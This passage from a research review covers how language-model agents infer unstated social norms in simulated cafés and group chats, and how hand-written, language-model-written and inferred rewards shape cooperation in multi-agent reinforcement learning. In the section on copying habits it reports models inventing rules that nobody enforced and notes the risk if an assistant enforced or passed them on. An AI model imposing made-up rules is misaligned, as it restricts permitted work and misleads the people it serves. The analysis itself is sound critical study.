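GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. Scores fell only a little in new layouts, which suggests that the two best models learned something more general than a safe route through one café.

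The ranking of those two is less certain. All the tests of a norm depend on the same guess, so each model's score is based on only 50 attempts at learning, and a gap of 11 percentage points could be due to chance.

People scored 88.0 per cent, much higher than any model, but this figure is based on the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, or about four attempts per norm. The figure matches success on 22 of the 25 norms. The average success rate would be 22 per cent if only one participant succeeded on each of those 22 norms, and about 88 per cent if everyone did. The result therefore shows that people can solve most of these tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

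The scores also may not hold for newer models. The seven models tested do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, both of which *RiskReason* (2026), a financial reasoning benchmark, lists as September 2026 releases. Scores ranged from 0 to 55 per cent, so a stronger model could do considerably better.

### Learning mainly from their own violations

To see how the models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each guess matched the true norm on a scale of 1 to 7. People who checked a sample of 300 ratings agreed or strongly agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and getting penalties.

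A model's guesses improved most after it broke the norm itself, improved less after it saw another agent break it, and barely changed after it saw others comply. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or had relied equally on watching others and on learning from their own mistakes.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol had concluded by step 40 that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none of them got a red cross. The model revised its guess only after its own move at step 96 drew a penalty.

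NormGym penalises every violation, so a single unpunished move was enough to rule out the guess. The instructions did not fully guarantee this, and the model might have supposed that the group overlooked some violations. But even if the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 violations all going unpunished would be about 1 in 80 million.

The comparison between kinds of evidence is less clear-cut than this example suggests. Most compliant moves fit many possible rules, so each move should change a guess about the rules only slightly. The test's format also made a model's own violations easier to use as evidence than those of other agents. The text given to the model mentioned its own penalties, while other agents' penalties appeared only as crosses in the picture. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it had been at fault.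 It listed where the other agents had stood but not whether they had received a cross. A model could use another agent's older penalty only if it had mentioned that penalty in its own reasoning at the time. A fairer test would record every agent's penalties in the same way.

### Learning from others in group chats

Some models can learn a norm from a written conversation in which everyone follows it. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) had models write the next message in 38 group chats of 20 to 34 messages. In each chat, two or three messages demonstrated an unstated norm, and nobody broke it or received a sanction. In one group, people answered yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In another, they responded to bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy.

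With no hint, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4 per cent of the chats, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 34.2 per cent. When the researchers hinted that there might be a repeated local pattern or norm in the conversation, Claude Fable 5 followed it in 81.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 84.2 per cent, but GPT-5.5 in only 36.8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers and could have favoured its own, but the overall pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 judged instead.

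The hint cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better in the chats than in the café, because models in NormGym are also told that there is a norm and asked to infer it. The kind of norm probably matters more. Answering only "yes" or "no" is a familiar way of talking, so two examples may be enough for a model to recall it. In the café, a model has to work out an unfamiliar rule from positions on a grid. The chats therefore test something between recalling a norm and learning one.

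In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), the group could also respond to violations with sanctions, such as calling out or mocking the offender. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, changed its tone or otherwise backed down after 84.3 per cent of sanctions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7 per cent. Four open-weight models did so after 58 to 72 per cent. Models responded more often to direct criticism than to mockery.

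The more demonstrations Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw before their first violation, the fewer violations they tended to commit afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The open-weight models showed no clear relationship. This is some evidence that the two stronger models learned from others, but a model that finds a norm easy may both see more demonstrations before first violating it and violate it less afterwards. Varying the number of demonstrations at random would separate the two explanations.

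### Copying habits along with rules

A newcomer that copies everything the others do can follow a norm without identifying it. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as always pausing after a move. The model still succeeded every time on six norms. It did worse on the other two, which ban the use of a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

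*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying. In its test, a small model joins two established agents as a newcomer and answers difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise they reply "No response." A second model looks at past exchanges and edits the newcomer's messages to fit.

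The best editing model, Gemma 4 31B, followed the rule about 69 per cent of the time. The editing models also struggled with rules that required using a word an exact number of times, so some failures had little to do with inferring norms. When the researchers gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, the editing models that followed the true rule most often also copied the most habits.

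Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when an unnecessary symbol carries no penalty and leaving out the right one means exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying left less room for the answer. The models still copied these habits. With Gemma 4 31B as editor, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half. By contrast, according to research cited in the paper, preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside.

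The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues tested a stronger model, and only on norms it had already mastered. They also found that the models' final guesses included many rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules when there was only one norm to find. Of all the rules it listed, 43 per cent had no basis and 29 per cent repeated the instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody enforced.

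Inferring norms that do not exist barely lowers joint success, because a newcomer can obey an imaginary ban and still complete its goals. False norms would matter more if an assistant enforced them or passed them on to other people. The Bayesian learner in the orchard also accepted many false norms, so the problem is not unique to language models.

Models also often copy others when no norm is involved. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, a 2026 study of groups searching a grid for the highest payoff, language models copied others in 77 per cent of cases and people in 54 per cent. People who copied more also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation was much weaker for the models (0.25).

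In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Agents could look at what a peer had chosen and earned. A simple algorithm earned more when it could do this, but three open-weight models showed no clear gain for the same amount of computation. When one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, copied a peer, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself in 93 per cent of the cases compared. But the group explored fewer options once its agents started copying, which the paper suggests is one reason why copying may not help.

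### Training for the task

Li and colleagues tried two kinds of training. In the first, they trained conventional reinforcement learning agents from scratch, one for each norm, for a million steps. Their hand-specified reward included the same 20-point penalty for violations. The better of two designs achieved joint success in 12.7 per cent of tests in the café and 2.0 per cent in new layouts. The penalties made the agents cautious, and in the café they spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. An agent can learn from a penalty that it did something wrong, but it still has to discover which feature of its action mattered.

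The second kind of training fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The researchers trained a separate version for each family of norms, so the test norms were always variants of a type the model had practised. They compared four exercises:

| Exercise | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
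| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge others' moves | 13.7% |

The combined exercise did best, but it led to only seven successes in 51 tests (13.7 per cent). The models had learned the exercises fairly well. For example, training on judging others' moves raised accuracy at that exercise from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent on norms the model had not practised, where guessing would score 50 per cent. But in the full test, the trained models barely changed their guesses after seeing other agents comply or receive penalties. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the larger models, which start with a much better grasp of the task.

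## Training experiments with hand-specified rewards

Whether an inferred objective does better than a hand-specified reward depends partly on which reward researchers choose for the comparison. Designers have written several kinds, and each can fail in a different way.

### Five rewards for the same choice

Suppose A and B share an orchard where apples grow only while somebody cleans a nearby river. If A leaves the cleaning to B, who does little of it, A eats 8 apples and B eats 2. If they take turns, they eat 6 each. If A does nearly all the cleaning, A eats 1 and B eats 13. The table shows how five rewards score these outcomes for A, where a is the number of apples A eats and b is the number B eats.

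| Reward for A | Formula | A avoids cleaning (8, 2) | They take turns (6, 6) | A does the cleaning (1, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | a | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Summed team reward | a + b | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Prosocial mix, α = 0.4 | (1 − α) · a + α · b | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Inequity aversion, envy 1, guilt 0.5 | a − envy · max(b − a, 0) − guilt · max(a − b, 0) | 5 | 6 | −11 |
| SVO target T = 45 degrees, w = 0.2 per degree | a − w · abs(T − θ), with tan θ = b / a | 1.8 | 6 | −7.1 |

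With an individual reward, A avoids the cleaning. The team reward counts only the total, so it favours the most unequal outcome. The other three favour taking turns, but only at suitable settings, so a designer has to find the right settings as well as the right formula. The prosocial mix is equivalent to an altruism level of α / (1 − α), and it ranks taking turns first only if α is between about 0.33 and 0.42. Below that range A leaves the cleaning to B, and above it A does all the cleaning.

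### A shared score and the idle agent

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways a shared team reward can mislead agents. First, an agent can receive spurious reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. The second is the "lazy agent" problem, which the paper illustrates with two footballers who share a reward for each goal. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

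In a simpler case from *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), two agents must trigger two switches to unlock a door, and both receive a reward of 1 whenever either triggers a switch. If one agent learns to trigger the switches before the other does, the other can stand idle and still collect 2, although the team would finish sooner if each took one switch.

Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward and changed the learner. Their program learns a separate value for each agent's actions and trains the sum of these values to predict the team's total:

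Q(h, a) ≈ Σ Q̃ᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far, aᵢ is its action, and h and a collect these for the whole team. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own term. In one task, two agents fetched items, and the team received a reward of 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The learned terms mostly separated each agent's contribution to the reward, although the environment provided only the team's reward.

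The comparison of methods covered seven two-agent tasks, with ten runs of each. Agents trained with separate values did much better than agents that learned independently from the team reward, and better than a single program that controlled both. One agent could still become lazy when the fetching task had a single narrow corridor, unless both agents used the same network weights.

A designer can also reward each agent for the difference its action made to the team's total reward. Sunehag and colleagues note that these difference rewards are easy to learn from but require knowledge of the whole system, which can make them impractical.

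### Concern, guilt and envy

The prosocial mix can be useful even when it changes only some players' rewards. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested it in a stag hunt where two players get 2 each if they hunt together, and a player who forages instead always gets 1. If a player who hunts alone loses 2, a selfish player should hunt only when it is at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt too. At α = 0.5, a player also counts the loss it would cause by leaving its partner to hunt alone, which lowers the threshold to 37.5 per cent. Two players with moderate doubts about each other are then more likely to settle on hunting.

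Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if just one of the two players has a high enough α, learning always leads to joint hunting. In their simulations of this game, one prosocial player was almost as effective as two. The benefit shrank in larger groups. In a five-player game where the project's success depends on whoever works least, coordination stayed poor even when all five players were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

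*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) takes its formula from a 1999 model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. In larger groups, the envy and guilt terms average over the other agents. Agents rarely receive rewards at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

The two terms helped in different games. In Cleanup, a game like the river example, groups of five guilty agents harvested well because two of them cleaned regularly. Envy did not help there, since punishing an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In an orchard game without a river, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent in a group of five could protect the apples by fining those who took too many.

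Fining was very wasteful. A fine takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target. Suppose agent B has an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results in these experiments. When agent A eats 8 apples and B eats 2, B's score, adjusted for envy and guilt, is −28. Fining A once raises that score to about −1, but the pair's total points fall from 10 to −41. Guilt avoids such losses, but it works only if nearly all agents have it, because selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

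When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. The envy and guilt terms therefore work partly by immediately penalising behaviour whose harm comes much later. This means that the weights on these terms that make training succeed are poor evidence of how much people care about one another, and weights inferred from people may not be the best ones for training.

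The SVO target came from *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, which trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In its orchard game, groups with a target of 0 degrees earned an average total of 588, and groups with 90 degrees earned 1,553. But equality, on a scale where 1 means equal rewards, fell from 0.90 to 0.29.

In the river example, with a target of 90 degrees, A scores cleaning at 0.1 and taking turns at −3, so A prefers to clean. If B has the same target, B also prefers to clean, but someone has to eat the apples. In the experiment, most agents served the others while a few specialised in collecting the reward. The paper treats this as a form of the lazy agent problem.

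Populations with a mixture of targets seemed to avoid it. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75 degrees earned 1,939, with an equality of 0.87, while populations in which every agent had a target of 90 degrees earned 564, with an equality of 0.41. The paper credits diversity, but its experiments did not include a uniform population at 75 degrees, so the lower average may explain much of the difference. Mixed and uniform populations were trained at the same average only at 45 degrees. There, the mixed populations earned more in the orchard game (764 against 666), but the difference was small compared with the variation between populations. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing at that average.

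### Estimating what others receive

All three social terms require each agent to know the others' rewards. A simulation can supply them, but car manufacturers have no reason to make their cars report their rewards to other manufacturers' cars. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this requirement in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*.

Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the other agents' true rewards in an ordinary social term. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, the method does not treat the other agent's choices as evidence of what that agent wants. The designer still chooses the social term and its weight.

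The researchers tested using the estimates either to add the social term to the agent's reward or to change how strongly learning reinforces each action while leaving the reward alone. They also tried a look-ahead, which adds an estimate of the future reward available from the other agent's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though apples are about to grow.

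The table covers three games. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever before the others can leave and earn 10 each, so the best possible total is 17. Clean Up has five agents, and Commons Harvest has seven. Each cell shows the group's total and then the poorest agent's return, averaged over eight training runs. Benevolent agents gain when the others' average result rises.

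| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | −0.3; −0.25 | 248; 5 | 211; 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0; −1 | 1,530; 0 | 657; 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the learning update | 15.7; −1 | 1,286; 83 | 416; 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0; −1 | 964; 96 | −1,935; −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 17.0; −1 | 1,353; 252 | 271; 0.3 |

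Agents can therefore learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They outperformed inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards, but this may be due to the look-ahead, which the agents with true rewards lacked.

The results in Commons Harvest are less encouraging. Benevolent agents with true rewards harvested more than those with estimates, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent. In both cases, the poorest agent did worse than the poorest agent in groups with no social term. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, with no term for the other agents, had a total of 302, with 31 for the poorest agent. Mohamed and colleagues therefore do not treat an even division in this game as evidence of cooperation.

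The method also requires each agent to receive everything the others observe and do during training. Rival car makers might be as reluctant to share this information as their rewards. In the main tests, all agents had the same reward function. In a further Clean Up test, the researchers made an apple worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents using estimated rewards still divided the results more evenly than agents using true rewards, but neither kind gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

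When agents could see only part of the map, the inequity-averse version stopped cooperating because the look-ahead estimated the other agents' positions incorrectly. The benevolent version still worked.

### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward, which is a third option besides specifying it by hand or inferring it from behaviour. In the two studies below where a model writes reward code, people still decide what counts as success, because the researchers select among the model's proposals using a task score that people specified, such as soups delivered. The result need not reflect how any group of people would choose to cook together.

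Lin and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of situations from one agent's point of view and choose which was better for the team. A network learned to score situations from these rankings, and each agent's reward was the rise in its score from one step to the next. In the two-switch task, agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps. They learned faster than agents given the team reward, with or without a hand-written bonus for whichever agent triggered a switch. Agents trained on rankings from a hand-written rule also reached the best return, so the advantage seems to come from frequent feedback to each agent, which a person could also have provided.

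Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had GPT-6.1 Sol write reward programs for Overcooked. In the Forced Coordination layout, where one chef has to supply the other, the chefs split 20 points for each delivered soup, but they never learned to deliver any with this reward alone. Overcooked's default reward also gives the chef who performs the action 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a useful dish pick-up and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Urgun and Gungor's manual reward uses the same bonuses but splits them equally between the chefs.

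The chefs earned an average of 65.6 per episode when bonuses were shared, but only 0.4 when bonuses went only to the acting chef. The supplying chef would still have received half the reward for every delivery, but early in training there were hardly any deliveries to learn from.

The researchers repeated the test with the best reward the language model had written, which gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 for each onion put in the pot. Giving all 6 to the cook left the total unchanged but cut the return from about 68 to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. This effect depends on the learner keeping each agent's reward separate. If it added the two rewards together, the split would not matter.

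Sharing credit kept both chefs working here because neither could make soup alone. In the two-switch task, it let one agent stand idle because either agent could trigger both switches alone. A designer therefore needs to know which agents can do each other's work before deciding how to share credit.

The default bonuses also wrongly reward chefs for picking up a soup that matches no order, and this version of the game lets chefs start cooking before a soup is complete. Chefs trained with the default reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

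The researchers wrote a diagnostic program that measured which actions a reward favoured, and the language model received these measurements. The model's first revision of the reward penalised worthless soups, and the chefs then earned nothing. Sharing credit for ingredients raised the return to 110.7 in a development run. Crediting the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup, and making a small correction to the penalties, raised it to 128.7.

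The next table gives the final averages over five new training runs, including results for a second kitchen and a foraging task scored from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Manual reward | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Selected language-model reward | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The evidence that the language model's reward beat the manual reward in Forced Coordination is weak. Its average lead was 21.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −8.8 to 50.3. The same reward scored about 68 in the credit test, which used different random seeds. Doubling the training raised its return to 168.0, but the interval for its lead still included zero (−9.6 to 44.3). The lead in the second kitchen was much larger.

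The training budgets also differed. Each final policy trained for 409,600 steps, but the search for the language model's reward could use up to six times as many additional steps, or about 2.5 million. The manual reward had no such search, and a designer given the same additional steps might also have found better bonuses.

A search this large would be easier to justify if the reward worked in more than one setting. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol write one reward program for a family of related tasks. The model developed each program on three scenarios. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new agents on two scenarios the model had not seen. Each policy trained for about 5 million steps, with ten runs per scenario.

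In the two unseen kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, returns were 58.2 and 52.5 per cent higher than with the default reward. In a simulated combat game, the win rate rose from 27.3 to 96.1 per cent in one battle and from 74.6 to 83.6 per cent in the other. GARDEN's average win rate across the two battles was 89.9 per cent, compared with 84.2 and 79.2 per cent for two simpler ways of using the language model. GARDEN made 155 calls to the model, while each simpler method made 18.

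These gains show that a reward can transfer to new layouts and teams, but the default reward was a weak baseline in the kitchens. It gave each bonus to the chef who acted, which had failed in Urgun and Gungor's version of Forced Coordination. Splitting the same bonuses equally would have been an easy and probably much stronger hand-specified alternative. The search also took up to 30 training runs for each family, so it makes most sense for a designer who expects to train teams in many related settings.

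## Training experiments that compare inferred and hand-specified rewards

Researchers often infer rewards because good ones are hard to write. For example, in *Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolutions for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, Yin, Yang and Watzenig (2025) proposed learning a reward from expert demonstrations so that teams dividing up tasks would depend less on handcrafted rewards. Few studies have directly tested whether agents do better with inferred rewards than with handcrafted ones.

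### What a fair comparison needs

When agents trained on an inferred reward outperform agents trained on a hand-specified one, the reward explains the difference only if little else differed. Both groups need the same learning algorithm, because a good algorithm can make up for a poor reward. They also need equal tuning and enough training time. In the foraging task that Urgun and Gungor used, agents with the manual reward had nearly twice the average return over training of agents with the task reward alone, but no advantage by the end, so stopping early would have made the manual reward look much better.

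The designer should also have the same information as the inference program. If the program learns from recordings that harvesters leave three apples on a patch, a designer who has watched those recordings can write a bonus for leaving three.

Choosing the score is harder. Agents tend to do well on any measure that went into their reward, so the test needs a different one, and reasonable measures can disagree. Besides the group's total, Mohamed and colleagues report Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls when some agents get very little:

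W = exp( (1/n) · Σ log(1 + Gᵢ) ) − 1

Here Gᵢ is agent i's return and n is the number of agents. In the river example, where A and B could eat 6 apples each, or 1 and 13 respectively, the unequal outcome has the higher total (14 against 12) but the equal one has the higher Nash welfare (6 against 4.3).

In Clean Up, which agents performed best depended on the measure. The benevolent agents with true rewards had the highest total reward but a Nash welfare of 70, compared with 270 for the inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards.

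The test should also include new conditions, such as a different layout or an unfamiliar partner, because the usual argument for inferring a reward is that an inferred reward still works when conditions change.

Mohamed and colleagues' experiment does not test inferred objectives, because their method is not a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but their procedure is a good model for the rest of the comparison. They trained all agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and tuned each kind of agent separately on three training runs. They then fixed the settings and compared the agents on eight new runs.

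### Scoring how an orchard recovers

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They wanted a reward that would help two harvesters cope with disruptions in the 8-by-8 orchard with 16 apples. They first recorded 500 episodes of 1,000 steps in which both agents acted at random. At step 500, a disruption removed some apples, always leaving at least one.

The researchers then scored each episode for cooperative resilience, a group's ability to keep up its collective performance through a disruption. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues had proposed this definition and a way to measure resilience in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024). The orchard version of the measure uses four indicators: how much each agent has eaten, how many apples are left, how unequally the agents have eaten, and how long they go between apples.

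For each indicator, the researchers compare the disrupted orchard with an undisturbed one:

ρ = (t_d + F · Δt_f + R · Δt_r) / (t_d + Δt_f + Δt_r)

Here t_d is the number of steps before the disruption, Δt_f is the number from the disruption to the lowest point, and Δt_r is the number of steps of recovery. F and R are the average ratios of the disrupted indicator to the undisturbed one during the decline and the recovery. The paper writes F and R as integrals, but an unaffected group scores 1 only if they are averages. Higher inequality and hunger are worse, so these indicators have to enter the formula in reversed form.

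Suppose the number of apples averages half the undisturbed number over the 100 steps it takes to reach its lowest point, then 80 per cent of the undisturbed number over the remaining 400 steps. The score for that indicator is (500 + 50 + 320) / 1,000 = 0.87.

An episode's overall score is the harmonic mean of its indicator scores, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.5 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.75.

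The score compares a group with its own undisturbed performance, so it does not measure how well the group does in normal conditions. Agents that eat 5 apples with or without a disruption get the full score for consumption, while agents that normally eat 40 and eat 30 after a disruption get a lower score.

### From a ranking to a reward

The scores rank the episodes by resilience, and the program looks for a reward function that gives the more resilient episode in any pair the higher total reward. This method, called preference-based inverse reinforcement learning, does not assume that the recorded agents were acting sensibly, unlike methods that learn from demonstrations. The 500 episodes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers tried three ways of choosing which pairs to use.

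They also tried two ways of measuring how badly a candidate reward fits a pair. Let D be the total reward of the more resilient episode minus that of the other. The two losses are

margin loss = max(0, δ − D)

probabilistic loss = log(1 + exp(−D))

where δ is the lead that the better episode should have. The researchers set δ either to 1 or to the gap between the two resilience scores. The second loss comes from a model in which a higher total reward makes an episode more likely, but not certain, to rank higher.

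Suppose one episode has a resilience score of 0.9 and an average of 10 apples on the tree, and another has a score of 0.6 and an average of 6 apples. If the total reward is a weight w times the average number of apples, the difference in total reward between the two episodes is D = 4w.

| Weight w | D | Margin loss, δ = 1 | Margin loss, δ = 0.3 | Probabilistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
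| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

When the weight is negative, the reward ranks the two episodes in the wrong order, and all three losses are high. As the program raises the weight, the margin losses reach zero, and this pair stops affecting the weight under those losses. The probabilistic loss keeps shrinking without reaching zero, so the pair continues to push the weight up until other pairs outweigh it.

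The researchers tried three forms of reward function: a weighted sum of six handcrafted features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and a neural network. They combined each form with six variants of the margin loss and three of the probabilistic loss, making 27 versions. They tested the learned rewards alone and in a hybrid that adds each agent's individual reward for eating apples. Both agents receive the same learned reward, so it works like a team reward.

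### Results in two orchards

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 500 episodes and then chose the best version. The resilience score ignores normal performance, so several versions with the probabilistic loss scored high even though their agents harvested very little. The researchers therefore also looked for high rewards, consistent results and few episodes in which an agent ate the last apple.

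The chosen version was a hybrid with a margin loss and handcrafted features: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent. The learned weights favour being close to apples and in dense parts of the tree, and penalise one agent being much closer to an apple than the other.

The final test had 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps, with three disruptions. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900. The researchers compared the hybrid agents with random agents, PPO agents that received 1 for each apple they ate, and agents trained with QMIX, a successor to the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues. With a reward of 1 per apple, the QMIX agents settled in areas without apples, so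 the researchers raised their reward to 10.

An agent ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of the hybrid group's episodes, far less often than in the other groups. The hybrid agents also ate significantly more apples than all three baselines, and their episodes lasted significantly longer. Their resilience was significantly higher than the random and PPO agents', but not significantly different from the QMIX agents'.

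The researchers repeated the process in a larger orchard with four agents and three trees, using 400 recordings of random behaviour. A tree disappeared for good once agents had stripped it. Testing ran for 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each and included no QMIX agents.

| Agents | Resilience | Apples eaten | Steps survived | Episodes in which an agent ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
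| Hybrid reward | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO, individual reward | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid agents scored higher than PPO on resilience, but the difference was not significant and was small compared with the variation between episodes (standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.47). The hybrid agents' episodes were significantly longer, and they ate significantly more apples. The extra apples seem to come almost entirely from their orchard lasting longer, since both groups ate about 1.2 apples per 100 steps.

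Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use eating the last apple as a sign of selfishness, but random agents, which have no selfish motive, ate it in every episode. The measure is therefore better read as a record of how often the orchard ran out.

### How much of the reward came from behaviour

The recorded agents moved at random, so they had no preferences, and a method that infers goals from actions should find none. All the information about which outcomes were desirable came from the resilience score, which the researchers had designed. The program used the recordings to learn which situations tend to go with a high score, and so turned a score for whole episodes into a reward for each step.

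This is still useful because calculating the resilience score requires an undisturbed orchard for comparison, and agents learn slowly from a single number at the end of a long episode. But the experiment tests a way of converting a hand-specified objective into a reward, not whether people's or agents' behaviour contains a better objective. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest using recordings of people in future work, which would come closer to testing this if the preferences came from people's choices instead of the designed score.

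The best version also needed the most input from its designers. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that its features contain knowledge about the orchard, and suggest that the versions without such features had too little data. They add that the features do not automatically produce good behaviour without weights learned from the rankings. None of the three baselines uses the same features with hand-chosen weights, a comparison that would have measured what the rankings contributed.

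The features may have helped for a reason unrelated to cooperation. They gave the hybrid agents feedback at every step on their distance from apples, whereas the PPO baseline received a reward only when an agent ate one. The baseline agents, which crowded into one corner of the grid and competed for the same apples, may have needed longer to learn. Willis and colleagues found that two well-trained selfish agents can avoid depleting the apples in Commons Harvest, though on a different map.

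### The missing team reward

None of the baselines had a well-tuned team reward. The simplest such reward is the sum of both agents' apples, which removes the dilemma in an orchard with two harvesters, but the researchers did not train PPO agents on it.

QMIX is the nearest substitute because it was designed for teams, but it is a different learning algorithm, so its results cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change which behaviour is best, so the QMIX agents' failure with the smaller reward suggests a problem with training. The researchers chose the hybrid from many versions but report only this rescaling of rewards as an adjustment for QMIX.

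The researchers also used the resilience score both to build the reward and to judge the agents. They fitted the reward to the score's rankings and considered resilience when choosing the best version. The agents never received the score during training and learned only from a reward that depends on the current state, so the researchers argue that this is not directly circular. A higher resilience score confirms that converting the score into a reward worked, but it is not independent evidence that the agents are better.

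The other measures are not fully independent either. Consumption is one of the score's indicators, and the researchers also selected for high rewards and for rarely eating the last apple. Episode length is closely related, because episodes end early when the apples run out. The new disruptions make the test more demanding, since agents could not succeed by adapting only to the one disruption used in selection. But the PPO baseline's reward was unrelated to surviving disruptions. A designer with that goal could have added a penalty for eating the last apple, which would have made a stronger baseline.

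The significance tests compare episodes, so they show how reliably one set of trained agents outperforms another, but not how often retraining with the same reward would produce equally good agents. Measuring that requires many separate training runs like those of Mohamed and colleagues.

### Cooperation from agents trained alone

Villin and Dimitrakakis credit *Cooperative multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning based on selfish expert and its behavior archives* (Fukumoto, Tadokoro and Takadama, 2020) with showing that cooperative behaviour can be obtained from demonstrators that do not cooperate. The 2020 method adds behaviour generated during training to the selfish experts' demonstrations.

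Ueki and Takadama developed a related method in *Multi-Agent Archive-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Improving Suboptimal Experts* (2024). They trained two agents separately to cross a maze, one from the top left to the bottom right and the other from the top right to the bottom left. Each learned a good route, but they collided when both were in the maze.

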